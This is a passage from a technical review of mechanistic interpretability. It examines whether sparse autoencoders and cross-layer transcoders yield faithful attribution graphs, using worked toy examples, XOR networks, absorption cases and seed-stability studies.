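2. More than one dictionary can do well on both.
3. Those dictionaries can produce different graphs for the same prompt.
4. So the training objective does not determine the graph.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since the usual training formulas contain nothing else. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if nobody could read the features. Researchers can change the objective. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) propose "feature anchoring" in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which ties learned features to known directions. It improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires knowing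 some directions in advance.

Premise 2 has support from theory, though less than one might think. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even for a fixed dictionary, several sparse sets of activations can represent the same vector equally well, and that learning the dictionary makes matters worse. Tang and colleagues study an idealised case in which the model's vectors really are sums of true features. Write $w_p^d$ for the direction of true feature $d$ in the dictionary's input and $w_r^d$ for its direction in the target. They show that the loss is approximately zero exactly when

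$$w_r^d = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,w_p^d) \quad \text{for every } d$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. In words, the dictionary has to give the right output for each true feature on its own. If it has more features than there are true ones, many dictionaries meet this condition, and some of them contain no true feature. In one of their demonstrations the encoder's directions are wrong and the decoder's directions compensate. The result covers SAEs and transcoders alike.

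However, the proof assumes that true features hardly ever occur together, and it uses a loss with no explicit sparsity penalty. A dictionary that reconstructs perfectly with the wrong features might still incur a higher sparsity penalty than one with the right features, so the theorem establishes only half of the premise.

The two-dictionary example covers both halves. Suppose the city number is never smaller than the New York number, which makes sense because New York is an American city. Then both dictionaries reconstruct every stream $(a, b)$ exactly. The activations sum to $a + b$ in dictionary A and to only $a$ in dictionary B, so the one with the odd combined feature actually scores better. (It still does if the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the writing direction, as the CLT objective does. For the stream (2, 1), the sums are then 3 and about 2.41.)

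If the training data also included the stream (0, 1), dictionary B would fail, because it can't represent the second number without the first. So whether the objective singles out one dictionary depends on the data. Shi and colleagues describe two positive results: a method that provably recovers the right directions when it can choose its inputs and observe the outputs, and a guarantee for a variant of the SAE when the activations arise in a particular way. For ordinary SAEs, they cite an analysis in which the best solution recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) adds that very general identifiability results exist, but require new formulations of the problem. Applying any of these guarantees to a language model would require showing that its activations satisfy the assumptions, or nearly do.

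Training can also get stuck in a poor solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which one learned feature has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), and the other is never active. The output is (½, ½) whichever true feature is present, yet no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves it. So when two trained dictionaries differ, one may be worse than the other.

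Premise 3 needs a qualification. Two dictionaries give effectively the same graph if they differ only in the order of their features, or if one doubles an activation and halves the corresponding writing direction. When both reconstructions are exact, the edges into any given target must also have the same sum. The graphs can still differ in which features supply that input, and with what sign.

The main reply, from Olah, is that matching the model at every layer limits how far a transcoder's method can differ from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues hope so too, and also rely on broad training data. But dictionaries A and B match the same layer perfectly and still imply different mechanisms, because matching a layer fixes the sum of what the features write but not how that sum divides into features. The match also holds only on data like the training data. The constraint is even weaker in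 a CLT, because an early feature can write directly to much later layers and skip steps that the model takes.

Some evidence suggests that training a dictionary to predict a layer's output narrows the choice of features more than training it to copy that output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders in a testbed with known features. The transcoder did better on every metric and in every sparsity setting tried, even though the activations fit the SAE's assumptions exactly and the transcoder has the harder optimisation problem, because its input does not include the output it must predict. A transcoder may therefore be more likely than an SAE to find the right features, although its mistakes do more damage to a circuit.

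### Another grain, or a false claim

The argument shows that graphs can differ, but not that any of them is wrong, since two different descriptions of one process can both be true. For example, a recipe with the step "make a white sauce" is consistent with one that lists butter, flour and milk.

Olah sorts the common worries about transcoders into two kinds. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is about whether the transcoder captures the true mechanism, and *simplicity* is about whether it captures the mechanism in the cleanest way. Simplicity fails, for example, if the model represents a quantity along a curve and the dictionary covers the curve with many separate features. Olah thinks this kind of failure makes the model harder to understand. A failure of faithfulness is worse, because the reader comes away believing something untrue. He adds that many worries involve both, and that faithfulness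 is probably a matter of degree.

Tracing the New York example one step further back leads to a false claim under dictionary B. Suppose one earlier feature recognises American cities and writes (2, 0), and another recognises New York and writes (0, 1). In dictionary A, each activates its counterpart. In dictionary B, the feature that writes (1, 0) must read along (1, −1) to have the correct activation, so it receives +2 from the city source and −1 from the New York source. Anyone who had labelled this feature "American city" would conclude that mentioning New York suppresses the model's representation of American cities, even though the New York source leaves the first coordinate, which carries that representation, unchanged at 2.

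The suppression is a *decomposition artifact*, meaning a node, edge or missing step that results from how the dictionary was trained and has no counterpart in the model's computation. The graph's arithmetic is still correct. New York lowers the later feature's input by 1 under both dictionaries, but the graph for dictionary B shows this happening through a suppression that does not occur in the model. With a more careful label, "American city other than New York", the edge would not be misleading. So an artifact can come from the dictionary and the label together, and the label is usually someone's summary of a list of examples.

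It is often much harder to tell the two cases apart. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues find "lookup table" features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They explain why a CLT needs such features. The input to a feature is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1{+}4) + f(2{+}3) = f(1{+}3) + f(2{+}4)$$

where $f$ is the feature's input before its threshold. If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and something has to come in between. The model's own neurons are subject to the same constraint, so an intermediate step of some kind is probably real. But many neurons working together could divide up the task in a way that no single feature can reproduce, and the particular table in the graph might then belong to the CLT. Ameisen and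 colleagues make no claim that their features are the most economical way to split up the computation. They also suspect that some of the less important ones, with roughly periodic responses, are artifacts.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* means that a dictionary has several narrow features where one broad feature would do. This might reflect finer distinctions in the model, but it can also occur when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Makelov and colleagues. The data came from two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space, so the correct number of features was two. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features got a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best two-feature dictionary. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so overfitting does not explain the result.

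In a graph, splitting turns one node into several with smaller edges. It also makes it harder to see when prompts share a step. For example, the graphs for Haiku's twelve "during" prompts have no "say during" feature in common. Ameisen and colleagues also report that features of this type became less general as the CLT grew, so the generality of the nodes depends on a dictionary size that the researchers chose. This doesn't tell us which size is right, because a small dictionary may miss distinctions that the model makes, and a large one may add distinctions that it doesn't.

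In *feature absorption*, a general feature stays off in some cases where it should be on, because a more specific feature already includes its contribution. In Dictionary B, for example, the (1, 1) feature alone reconstructs the stream (1, 1), so the city feature is off. The graph then has no city node, although the text is about an American city.

Chanin and colleagues, whose derivation Shi and colleagues retell, show why training pushes towards this. Suppose the stream is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), and slide gradually from dictionary A to dictionary B by letting the New York feature write $(\delta, 1)$ and the city feature read $(1, -\delta)$, with $\delta$ going from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is exact all the way. The average sum of activations is

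$$p_{10} + p_{11}\,(2 - \delta)$$

where $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ are the probabilities of (1, 0) and (1, 1). It falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty at no cost in accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that this covers one family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. On the other hand, the derivation doesn't require superposition, only that one property implies another, and language is full of such pairs.

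Absorption also occurred in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on words beginning with S and agreed fairly well with a classifier trained to detect them (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it did not activate on the word "short". When the researchers switched off a feature specific to "short", the score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter. Switching off any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, so that feature had been carrying the first-letter information.

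A graph for spelling "short" would lead straight from the word to the letter S, whereas graphs for most other S-words would pass through a node for the first letter. This difference might come entirely from the dictionary, even though it would look as if the model remembers the spelling of "short" and works out the others by a rule. How common this is remains uncertain. Average absorption rates in the study reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, but they depend on hand-set thresholds, and the tests on the trained model covered only first letters.

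Using a smaller dictionary has its own risk. If it has too few features, it can lower its reconstruction error by blending properties that tend to occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. Shi and colleagues point out that such a blend is not always a mistake, because models sometimes merge correlated properties themselves.

### Supernodes as a repair

Researchers usually group split features into supernodes. This often works well on a single prompt, and merging the three "Digital" features in the acronym example loses little.

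It is hard to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes sometimes because they are active in similar contexts, sometimes because they promote similar words, and sometimes because they have similar edges. They choose the criterion that matters for their claim about the mechanism, so the grouping depends partly on the hypothesis the diagram is meant to illustrate. They also allow features with several meanings, as long as one of them fits. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode, for instance, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

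Grouping features can also make two dictionaries appear to agree by hiding their differences. If each dictionary's two features in the New York example are grouped into one supernode, both graphs show a single node with an edge of +1 to the later feature, and dictionary A's graph no longer shows the inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues would probably not make this group, because they generally want the members of a supernode to have effects of the same sign. But that rule applies only to the features a dictionary has, so it would exclude A's pair, with edges of +2 and −1, but not B's, with edges of +1 and 0.

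Absorption is harder to repair than splitting. A researcher can add the "short" feature to a "starts with S" supernode, but only after discovering that it carries this information, which the texts that activate it would not suggest. Ameisen and colleagues expect a proper solution to need dictionaries in which general and specific features coexist. Several groups have proposed nested dictionaries for this purpose, but Shi and colleagues observe that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance that the model may not use.

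### More than one circuit without any dictionary

Some of the ambiguity would remain even with perfect features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) worked directly with the neurons of networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

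A search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answer when everything else is removed, found 85 perfect ones. Each neuron in a circuit was then matched to the logic gates it might be computing, given its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for its intermediate values in the network. To test each placement of those values, they replaced the activity of some neurons with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With just two candidate algorithms, 159 placements passed perfectly, including placements for both algorithms.

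As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which have to learn many tasks. But 3,209 valid circuits were also found in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

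The totals probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both could be true if the network holds a value in two places. XOR also has only four possible inputs (the researchers added some noise), so it is an easy test for an explanation to pass. The test is even weaker for an attribution graph, because the graph describes a single prompt.

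One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter, because a graph that lets people predict and control a model may be enough. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable as long as researchers say what their explanations are for. It is less satisfying for predicting how a model will behave on unusual inputs, where mechanisms that agree on other inputs may behave differently.

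### Interventions and their limits

Šekrst and Geld make the philosophical argument that if a CLT is judged only by whether its outputs match the model's, two mechanisms that agree in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the CLT correspond to nothing in the model. They compare this to biologists' use of model organisms, where inferring from mice to humans depends on a similarity that researchers often assume but seldom test.

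Šekrst and Geld also give the best reply, which is that researchers don't rely on matching outputs alone. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the Dallas example, the original model, Haiku, answered "Sacramento". If the CLT had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in experiments like this. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the CLT.

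The New York example illustrates that limit. Removing A's New York feature changes the stream from (2, 1) to (2, 0), so the later feature's input rises from 1 to 2, as A's graph predicts. Removing B's (1, 1) feature changes the stream from (2, 1) to (1, 0), so the input stays at 1, as B's graph predicts. Both graphs pass because each experiment changes the model along a direction from its own dictionary.

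We can distinguish the two dictionaries by testing a state on which their predictions differ. If we set the stream to (0, 1), the later feature's true input is −1, which matches dictionary A's prediction. In dictionary B, only the (1, 1) feature becomes active, and the prediction is 0. But the model never reached (0, 1) on the training data, so a defender of dictionary B could argue that the result is irrelevant to how the model handles ordinary text.

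## Tests on toy models whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true circuit behind a language model's answer, so researchers can't easily prove that part of a graph is an artifact. They can avoid this problem by training dictionaries on small networks whose mechanism they chose themselves. If the circuit described using the dictionary contains a node that the network lacks, or omits a step that the network takes, the error comes from the dictionary.

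### A feature for one repeated input

Olah used a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned almost exactly these neurons as its features.

He then made one input much more common than the others. The point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ now made up 5% of the data, and the transcoder learned a new feature that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

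$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\,p \cdot x - b)$$

where $s$ and $b$ are learned constants. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. The original network gives $p$ no special treatment and works out its three absolute values separately. The transcoder's features for the three individual numbers also changed, tilting so that they stay off on $p$. A graph for this input would show one node recognising the whole of it, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised it.

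The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. On $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features and the datapoint feature does the job alone. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, the transcoder saves $2\lambda$ whenever $p$ comes up, or $0.1\lambda$ per training example when $p$ is 5% of the data. The saving disappears if the input is never repeated or if sparsity costs nothing. This fits what Olah found when he varied both settings, which was that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. (He measured memorisation by how much further a feature writes along $p$ than along any one of its three coordinates. A feature that writes exactly $p$ scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$, and one that writes a single coordinate scores 0. He calls the measure crude.)

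Language models memorise some passages, so a datapoint feature in a real transcoder could be correct. It is also unclear how far the 5% result applies to real models. No passage of text makes up 5% of an ordinary training corpus, but a feature that replaces dozens of others would reduce the sparsity penalty by much more than $2\lambda$ each time it is active. Olah asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's short talk at a lab meeting.

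### Matching the derivatives

The datapoint feature gives the right output on $p$ but a wrong one as soon as the input changes slightly. Suppose its activation is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, which is 1 on $p$, and no other feature is active near $p$. If $x_3$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (1, 1, 0.9), while the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes a little. At $p$, for the first three numbers, the two Jacobians are

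$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the sum of the squared differences between the entries to the training objective:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Here the penalty is 6, because six entries are 1 where they should be 0. Computing the whole matrix for a real layer would take an extremely large amount of computation. One can instead multiply both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compute the squared difference between $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ and $J_{\text{TC}}v$, which takes little computation and is proportional to the full penalty on average.

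Olah also gives a deeper reason for using the Jacobian. Many different sets of weights describe the same layer, because one can reorder or rescale its neurons just like a dictionary's features. The Jacobian stays the same under all these changes. For a ReLU layer it equals

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active on}\ x} w_{\text{out},i}\, w_{\text{in},i}^{\top}$$

so its values across many inputs reflect what the neurons read and write, and which of them are active together.

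In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly tilted.

A transcoder could lower this penalty without becoming more faithful by learning features with very large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, the activation $\text{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x_1 = 1$, but its slope there is 100. If a feature with this activation writes with a weight of 0.01, it adds 1 to an entry of the Jacobian and only 0.0001 to the output. A penalty on the sum of activations is tiny for such a feature. The tanh penalty is closer to a count of active features, and Olah reports that it helps significantly. He also suggests penalising each active feature's own contribution to the Jacobian.

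He doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly. If the model is in superposition, it may spread one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, the Jacobian has one strong component for the feature and about nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons represent. The weak components are interference from sharing neurons, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them.

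The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well existing transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models match the Jacobian.

### A skipped step in a two-layer network

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, because its features may write to layers later than the one they read from. Georg Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which began as a one-week research sprint. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

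$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. When $a = +1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = +1$, $e = \text{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $h = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer gets $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so $i = 1$ and the expression is true. If $c$ changes to +1, $h$ becomes 0, the second layer gets $1 - 1 = 0$, and the expression is false.

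The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer in the CLT. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. But under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer, which worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and the other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs is false. These features wrote the second layer's output directly.

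A single feature can detect a whole combination because each combination has its own pattern of signs. For the input worked through above, $\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$ is 1, and for the other 15 inputs it is 0. A CLT feature with this activation can write $e$, $h$ and $i$ at once.

The resulting graph wrongly shows no influence of $e$ and $h$ on $i$. Setting $e$ and $h$ to zero between the two layers lowers the network's $i$ from 1 to 0. Lange and colleagues similarly argue that breaking the connection between the layers breaks the computation, which would not happen if the two layers were just building up the same feature together.

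The PLTs kept the second step. This was partly inevitable, because in a PLT only second-layer features can write the second layer's output. But those features could have read the original inputs $a$ to $d$, which are still in the residual stream at that point. Four lookup features reading $a$ to $d$ would have been just as sparse as one feature reading $e$ to $h$. The trained PLT read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

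### Why skipping a step is cheap

The CLT objective charges a feature according to its activation and the length of its decoder vectors strung together. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length $r$ in each, the combined length is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, would cost $Nr$ in total. Writing to 25 layers costs a single feature only five times as much as writing to one. The tanh makes the extra layers cheaper still, because a feature that is already near the maximum penalty can add decoders at almost no cost. In a CLT with TopK, which limits the number of active features and has no penalty on decoders, they are free.

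The table shows the effect on the XOR network for an input that makes the expression true. It compares three ways of writing the three required values, each of size 1. The penalties leave out the tanh.

| Features used | Number active | Cost with decoders strung together | Cost with each layer's length added separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writes $e$, $h$ and $i$ | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |
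| One writes $e$ and $h$, and a second-layer feature writes $i$ | 2 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |
| One for each of the network's neurons | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Skipping the second layer gives the lowest value of the standard penalty. The datapoint feature in the absolute-value model gets the same reduction within a single layer, since its penalty for writing to three coordinates is $\sqrt{3}$ instead of 3.

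This argument applies to the best available solutions, but training did not find one. On average, 1.25 of the network's own neurons are active on each of the 16 inputs, so a CLT that copied them would have an L0 of 1.25. A perfect lookup table, with one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active, would have an L0 of only 0.75. The CLT that the researchers describe in detail had an L0 of about 2. The penalty favours a table, but the trained CLT was less sparse than the mechanism it replaced, so the penalty may not fully explain the shortcut.

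In real models the evidence is mixed. Lange and colleagues found that a CLT for GPT-2 has far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, as the argument predicts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a different pattern in Qwen3-8B. Its CLTs keep the $K$ most active features on each token, counted over all layers together, so training determines which layers get them. Although this design doesn't penalize extra decoders, most of the features went to the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. So features don't always concentrate in the early layers when extra decoders are unpenalized, though features in the middle layers may still skip steps.

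### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to the CLT, none of which they had tested systematically. The one they find most promising is to measure the decoder length for each layer separately and add up the results, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs $N$ times the penalty. In the XOR example this removes the advantage of skipping the second layer, but it only makes the penalties for the first two options in the table equal. If the tanh were applied to the total, the single feature would still have the lower penalty, because the tanh flattens out.

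A commenter on the original write-up informally tried a penalty of this kind on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. The penalty also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the tanh harder to tune. No other trial of the idea came up in the discussion.

Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, for instance the next five. A model with 80 layers would then need about 400 sets of decoder weights instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within the window, but a property that persists through the whole model would need several features. One could also penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features, though this might force features into layers that do very little. The last proposal is to reward features whose activations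 track those of real neurons.

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of the paper makes the same claims as the original write-up and still calls the evidence from language models preliminary.

### Objections to the XOR model

The researchers concede that a network with 16 possible inputs and hand-set weights may not resemble a language model. A lookup table is feasible here because it needs few entries. If the network computed the AND of $k$ XORs in the same way, it would need $2k + 1$ neurons, while the table would need $2^k$ features just for the combinations that make the expression true. For $k = 20$, that is 41 neurons against more than a million features. This shortcut may therefore be impractical for a deep computation with many possible inputs. But researchers have also used attribution graphs to find small tables in real models, such as the one for adding final digits, and the shortcut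 would be feasible there.

One commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers. The commenter thought that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and that this should be easy to test here because the network also accepts numbers other than +1 and −1. The perfect lookup table does fail on such an input. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. The table's features have activations such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$, which are all 0 on this input, so the table predicts 0 for both. The trained CLT might behave differently, since its features were not exactly these.

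Lange welcomed the suggestion but replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would always match, but an accurate graph of one would not describe how the other works. Whether that matters depends on whether the graph is meant to predict outputs or to show how the network computes them.

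Another commenter asked why it matters that the CLT uses one layer when one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to teach us how the original network solved the task, rather than to reconstruct its output perfectly, and the original used two steps. The intervention on $e$ and $h$ supports him, because the one-layer account doesn't only leave out detail but also gives the wrong answer about what happens when the intermediate values change.

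### Larger models with known parts

*Sparse Transformer* tests dictionaries on a model that processes real text. The model is a five-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which exactly eight are active on any token. This sparsity makes the neurons specialised enough to serve as the true features. Given a description of a neuron, GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether it would be active on a given text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

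The paper trains an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLP layers, with the right number of features and the right number active. For each neuron, it then finds the dictionary feature whose writing direction is most similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two:

| Dictionary | Normalised reconstruction error | Average cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
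| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of only about 0.24, so the transcoder has clearly recovered some of the layer's real structure. But although it reconstructs the layer with an error of just 1%, its features are still, on average, far from the neurons they should match.

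This test is favourable in some ways, because the right number of features is known, whereas nobody knows it for an ordinary model. The neurons also don't each have to represent many features, as they do in superposition. The paper did compress the layer into 1,024 ordinary neurons, each of which drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones. Training a transcoder on the compressed layer, to see whether it recovers the original 8,192 neurons, would be closer to the situation in real models. The comparison also covers only the features of one layer, so it can't show whether a transcoder's graph would have the right edges between layers.

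Researchers can also use a tool called tracr to compile a program directly into a transformer's weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) does this for four small tasks on lists, such as reversing a list and sorting it. The paper uses SAE features to score the query, key and value vectors of each attention head, and the scores perfectly separate the vectors in the true circuit from the rest. This is a success for dictionaries, but finding which parts of the model belong to the circuit is a much easier problem than tracing how one feature causes another, which the method does not do.

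Known mechanisms also let researchers check the scores they use to evaluate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten small models with known circuits and built rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of the right components for wrong ones. They compared two measurements. One was how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts when everything outside the circuit took its values from other prompts. The other was a faithfulness score based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's.

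The ablation faithfulness score of Marks and colleagues replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. When a score of this kind was used to compare a known circuit with a rival, the circuit with worse answers scored higher in up to 15.6% of comparisons, depending on the task. With zeros instead of averages, this rose to 77.2% on one task. On another, the higher-scoring circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the lower-scoring ones.

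The likely reason is that the parts left in the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, and a circuit can score well by handling those inputs. Geng and colleagues could reverse the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases from their wider experiments by restoring some of the original signals. But their standard for a better circuit also depends on replacing values, so it does not directly measure whether the mechanism is right. They studied circuits of attention heads and MLPs without dictionaries, but feature circuits scored by ablation face the same problem.

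### A known circuit in GPT-2

Few researchers have applied CLTs to a mechanism already known from other work. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, describes applications of the method as limited and gives two examples. One is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, researchers had found that certain MLP neurons in this model raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Dunefsky and colleagues had also analysed this circuit with per-layer transcoders.

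Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, drew the graph for the prompt about 1711, and picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely next tokens. They then ran about a hundred versions of the prompt with different starting years to see which years each feature promoted.

Much of the graph matched the earlier work. Many strong features came from the last part of "1711" and led to the end of the prompt. Some of the most influential ones promoted large numbers and, in ordinary text, were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. The method found this without the original study's laborious interventions.

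The details differed from the original study, where the neurons respond to the starting year, so the point at which they switch from lowering scores to raising them moves with it. The strongest CLT feature for the answer "18" promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features were extremely narrow. One was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. Many such features could together produce the correct behaviour, but they look more like entries in a table than a comparison of two numbers. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers.

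Goodfire also found features with no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promotes even years after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it is most active before the second half of a contrast, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Another feature promotes multiples of five.

It is hard to say which of these differences are artifacts. The original study only partly reverse-engineered the mechanism, so GPT-2 may use a feature for even and odd numbers that the earlier method missed. The original study also selected units by combining results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected features from one, which would favour features specific to 1711. Goodfire suggests that averaging over prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its measure of a feature's effect may also be misleading, because it adds up everything a CLT feature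 writes to later layers without accounting for how those layers respond. For several features, the measured effects didn't match the texts that activated them, and Goodfire could not explain why.

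## Retraining the dictionary with a new seed or size

In an ordinary language model, researchers have no known features to check a dictionary against, but they can check whether training finds the same features twice. They train two dictionaries on the same activations and change only one thing, usually the number of features or the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then count how many features in one dictionary have a counterpart in the other. When only the seed differs, this count measures *seed stability*.

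### Counting matches

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because features have no fixed numbering, the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the reading directions and once on the writing directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

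A simpler rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features may have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share this way, so the choice between these rules matters little.

The threshold matters more, because two features can match and still have different edges. A cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees) is far too high to be chance, but each unit vector still has a component of length 0.71 perpendicular to the other. A later feature that reads exactly this component of one vector would have a strong edge from that feature and none from the other.

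Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner (cosine 0.10) responded to characters inside longer words.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds, with the data samples changed too. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work in which more than 90% of features matched between GPT-2 SAEs. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations, a design that Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. In their experiments, the share of matching features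 fell when they added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

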